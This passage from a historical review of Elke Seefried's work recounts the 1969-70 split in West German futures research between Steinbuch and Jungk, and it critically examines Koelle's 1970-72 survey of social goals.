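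In November 1969 the dispute became public at SYSTEMS 69, a conference in Munich that Steinbuch organised for the GfZ and the ZBZ. About 750 people from industry came, along with 250 scientists, some 50 officials and a few politicians. Admission cost 145 marks. Steinbuch wanted to inform the public about "foreseeable technical progress", and companies exhibited videophones and other new devices. Microphones and slide projectors kept failing, and hecklers called the conference "wrongly programmed", a reference to his book.

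Jungk told the audience that futures research should invent new futures and radically criticise the present. He had obtained a travel grant from the Volkswagen Foundation for a group of his students from Berlin, who complained that an elite was presenting its own ideas of the future as the only possible ones. They wanted less lecturing and more discussion of how technology would affect society. After Jungk left, Steinbuch had their microphone switched off. Part of the audience then sided with them, and a group of about 80 drafted leaflets and questions in the hall and a nearby beer cellar.

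Steinbuch defended himself by saying that other events would deal with the social questions, and that people had to understand a technology before discussing its consequences. The second point has some merit, since someone who misunderstands a data bank will probably misjudge its dangers. But the students asked a speaker whether the planned data banks might give power to whoever controlled the information, and whether data processors should take something like the Hippocratic oath. These were sensible questions that technical knowledge alone could not answer. The students' complaint about an elite was also largely fair, as more than two thirds of those present came from industry. It was less fair to the programme, in which Krauch and his former colleague Horst Rittel argued for letting citizens help set the goals of research and urban planning.

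Over the following months the argument moved from futures research to capitalism. In early 1970 Jungk wrote to his old friend Proske that economic interest groups and an overgrown bureaucracy really governed West Germany. He now favoured a "humane socialism" achieved through political pressure, though he rejected violence and a dictatorship of the proletariat. Proske replied that Jungk wanted to use futures research to overthrow the existing order, and broke with him.

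Steinbuch went further and called on readers of the conservative daily *Die Welt* to save futurology from the "neo-Marxists". He accused them of drawing up wish lists without asking whether anyone could carry them out, and of claiming a higher reason that no experience could refute. He had a point about some of them. A socialist collective at a Berlin teacher training college, for example, wrote in a 1970 volume that only a change in the ownership of production could solve schools' problems. But as Seefried notes, experience couldn't yet refute Steinbuch's own long-range forecasts either. He also compared his opponents to the Nazis, which was ugly in a dispute with Jungk and Flechtheim, who had both fled Nazi Germany.

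Steinbuch pressed for Jungk's removal from the GfZ, calling it an "amputation". At the general meeting in February 1970 the board proposed not to re-elect Jungk to the action committee. Flechtheim objected, but Jungk accepted the decision, and Steinbuch agreed to step back as well. During a break, Jungk took one of Steinbuch's letters from Fritsch's papers and later passed it to the press. In March he left the GfZ and publicly attacked the kind of futures research that was run by powerful elites and closed to lay people. Holste, Proske and Altmann distanced themselves too, and Steinbuch gradually withdrew from the field.

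The GfZ lost its best-known members, but its membership grew from 35 individuals and five organisations in March 1969 to more than 180 by the end of 1971. Seefried writes that the association became more settled, though few of its new working groups produced much.

Seefried calls this process "ideologization", meaning that disagreements about method became political creeds on both sides. She attributes it to the protests of 1968, the revival of Marxist ideas and the Nazi past. She argues that the Nazi past left every group of West German futures researchers unable to trust in steady, gradual progress and afraid that the past might return. British and American researchers had a more pragmatic tradition to draw on.

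This explains the bitterness well, since both sides invoked National Socialism. It explains the split less well, because a young Dutch researcher, Bart van Steenbergen, drew the same contrast between "critical" and "establishment" futurology at a conference in Kyoto, where Jungk and the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung supported him. Proske had also used the word "ideologization" against Jungk. Seefried is fairer than Proske because she applies it to Steinbuch as well, but the word draws attention away from the ordinary conflicts of interest that started the quarrel. Friedrichs could dislike a subsidy for Volkswagen without any ideological motive, and committee members of any politics might have resented learning so late about their own chairman's plans for an institute.

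### A survey of goals

At the ZBZ, meanwhile, Koelle was trying to find out what people wanted. In 1970 he invited readers of its journal to fill in a questionnaire repeatedly, much as in the Delphi method. He asked them to weigh goals such as ending hunger, distributing income fairly and enjoying beauty, both for themselves and as a "typical West European" would, for the present and for the year 2000. He hoped to discover a "valid value system" on which a large part of society could act. Seefried suspects that Jungk suggested the project but found no proof.

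The first round, in 1971, had 150 participants. Protecting the environment came top for Western Europe in 2000 with 8 per cent, followed by the best possible education with 6.9, social security with 6.4 and the elimination of physical disease with 5.9. Seefried takes the first figure to mean that 8 per cent of respondents expected the environment to be the most important goal. This can't be right if each person named one goal, because one person out of 150 is almost 0.7 per cent, which is more than the 0.5-point gap between education and social security. The figures are more likely to be average shares of the total weight. In either case, no goal stood out enough to be the basis of a common value system.

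The respondents did surprise Koelle on one point, the environment, which he had originally left off his list of goals. The survey had some value because it revealed this omission. But 100 of the 150 participants expressed doubts about the method or suggested improvements.

For the third round, in 1972, Koelle dropped unattainable goals such as the end of all disease and grouped the rest under "quality of life". The 172 people who answered this time averaged 18 years of education and training, and only 16 per cent were women. When they judged for themselves, they ranked physical quality of life first, with less pollution far ahead of everything else, and gave little weight to material goods such as housing.

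The survey could show what interested a group of highly educated readers of a futures journal, and that they were worried about the environment by 1971. Because the respondents had selected themselves, their answers could not establish what West Europeans wanted. People with good homes, for example, may rank housing low. Koelle also asked the respondents to set priorities for the people of a developing country, which could reveal only how they imagined such people. Even with a representative sample, the averages could have been misleading. If half the population cares only about clean air and the other half only about jobs, the average gives both equal weight, although nobody holds that view.

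Koelle seems to have learned from the criticism. By 1972 his team no longer expected to find a value system for the whole of society. The team listed the goals that people chose most often, tracked how the weights of these goals changed, and hoped to repeat the experiment with a representative sample.
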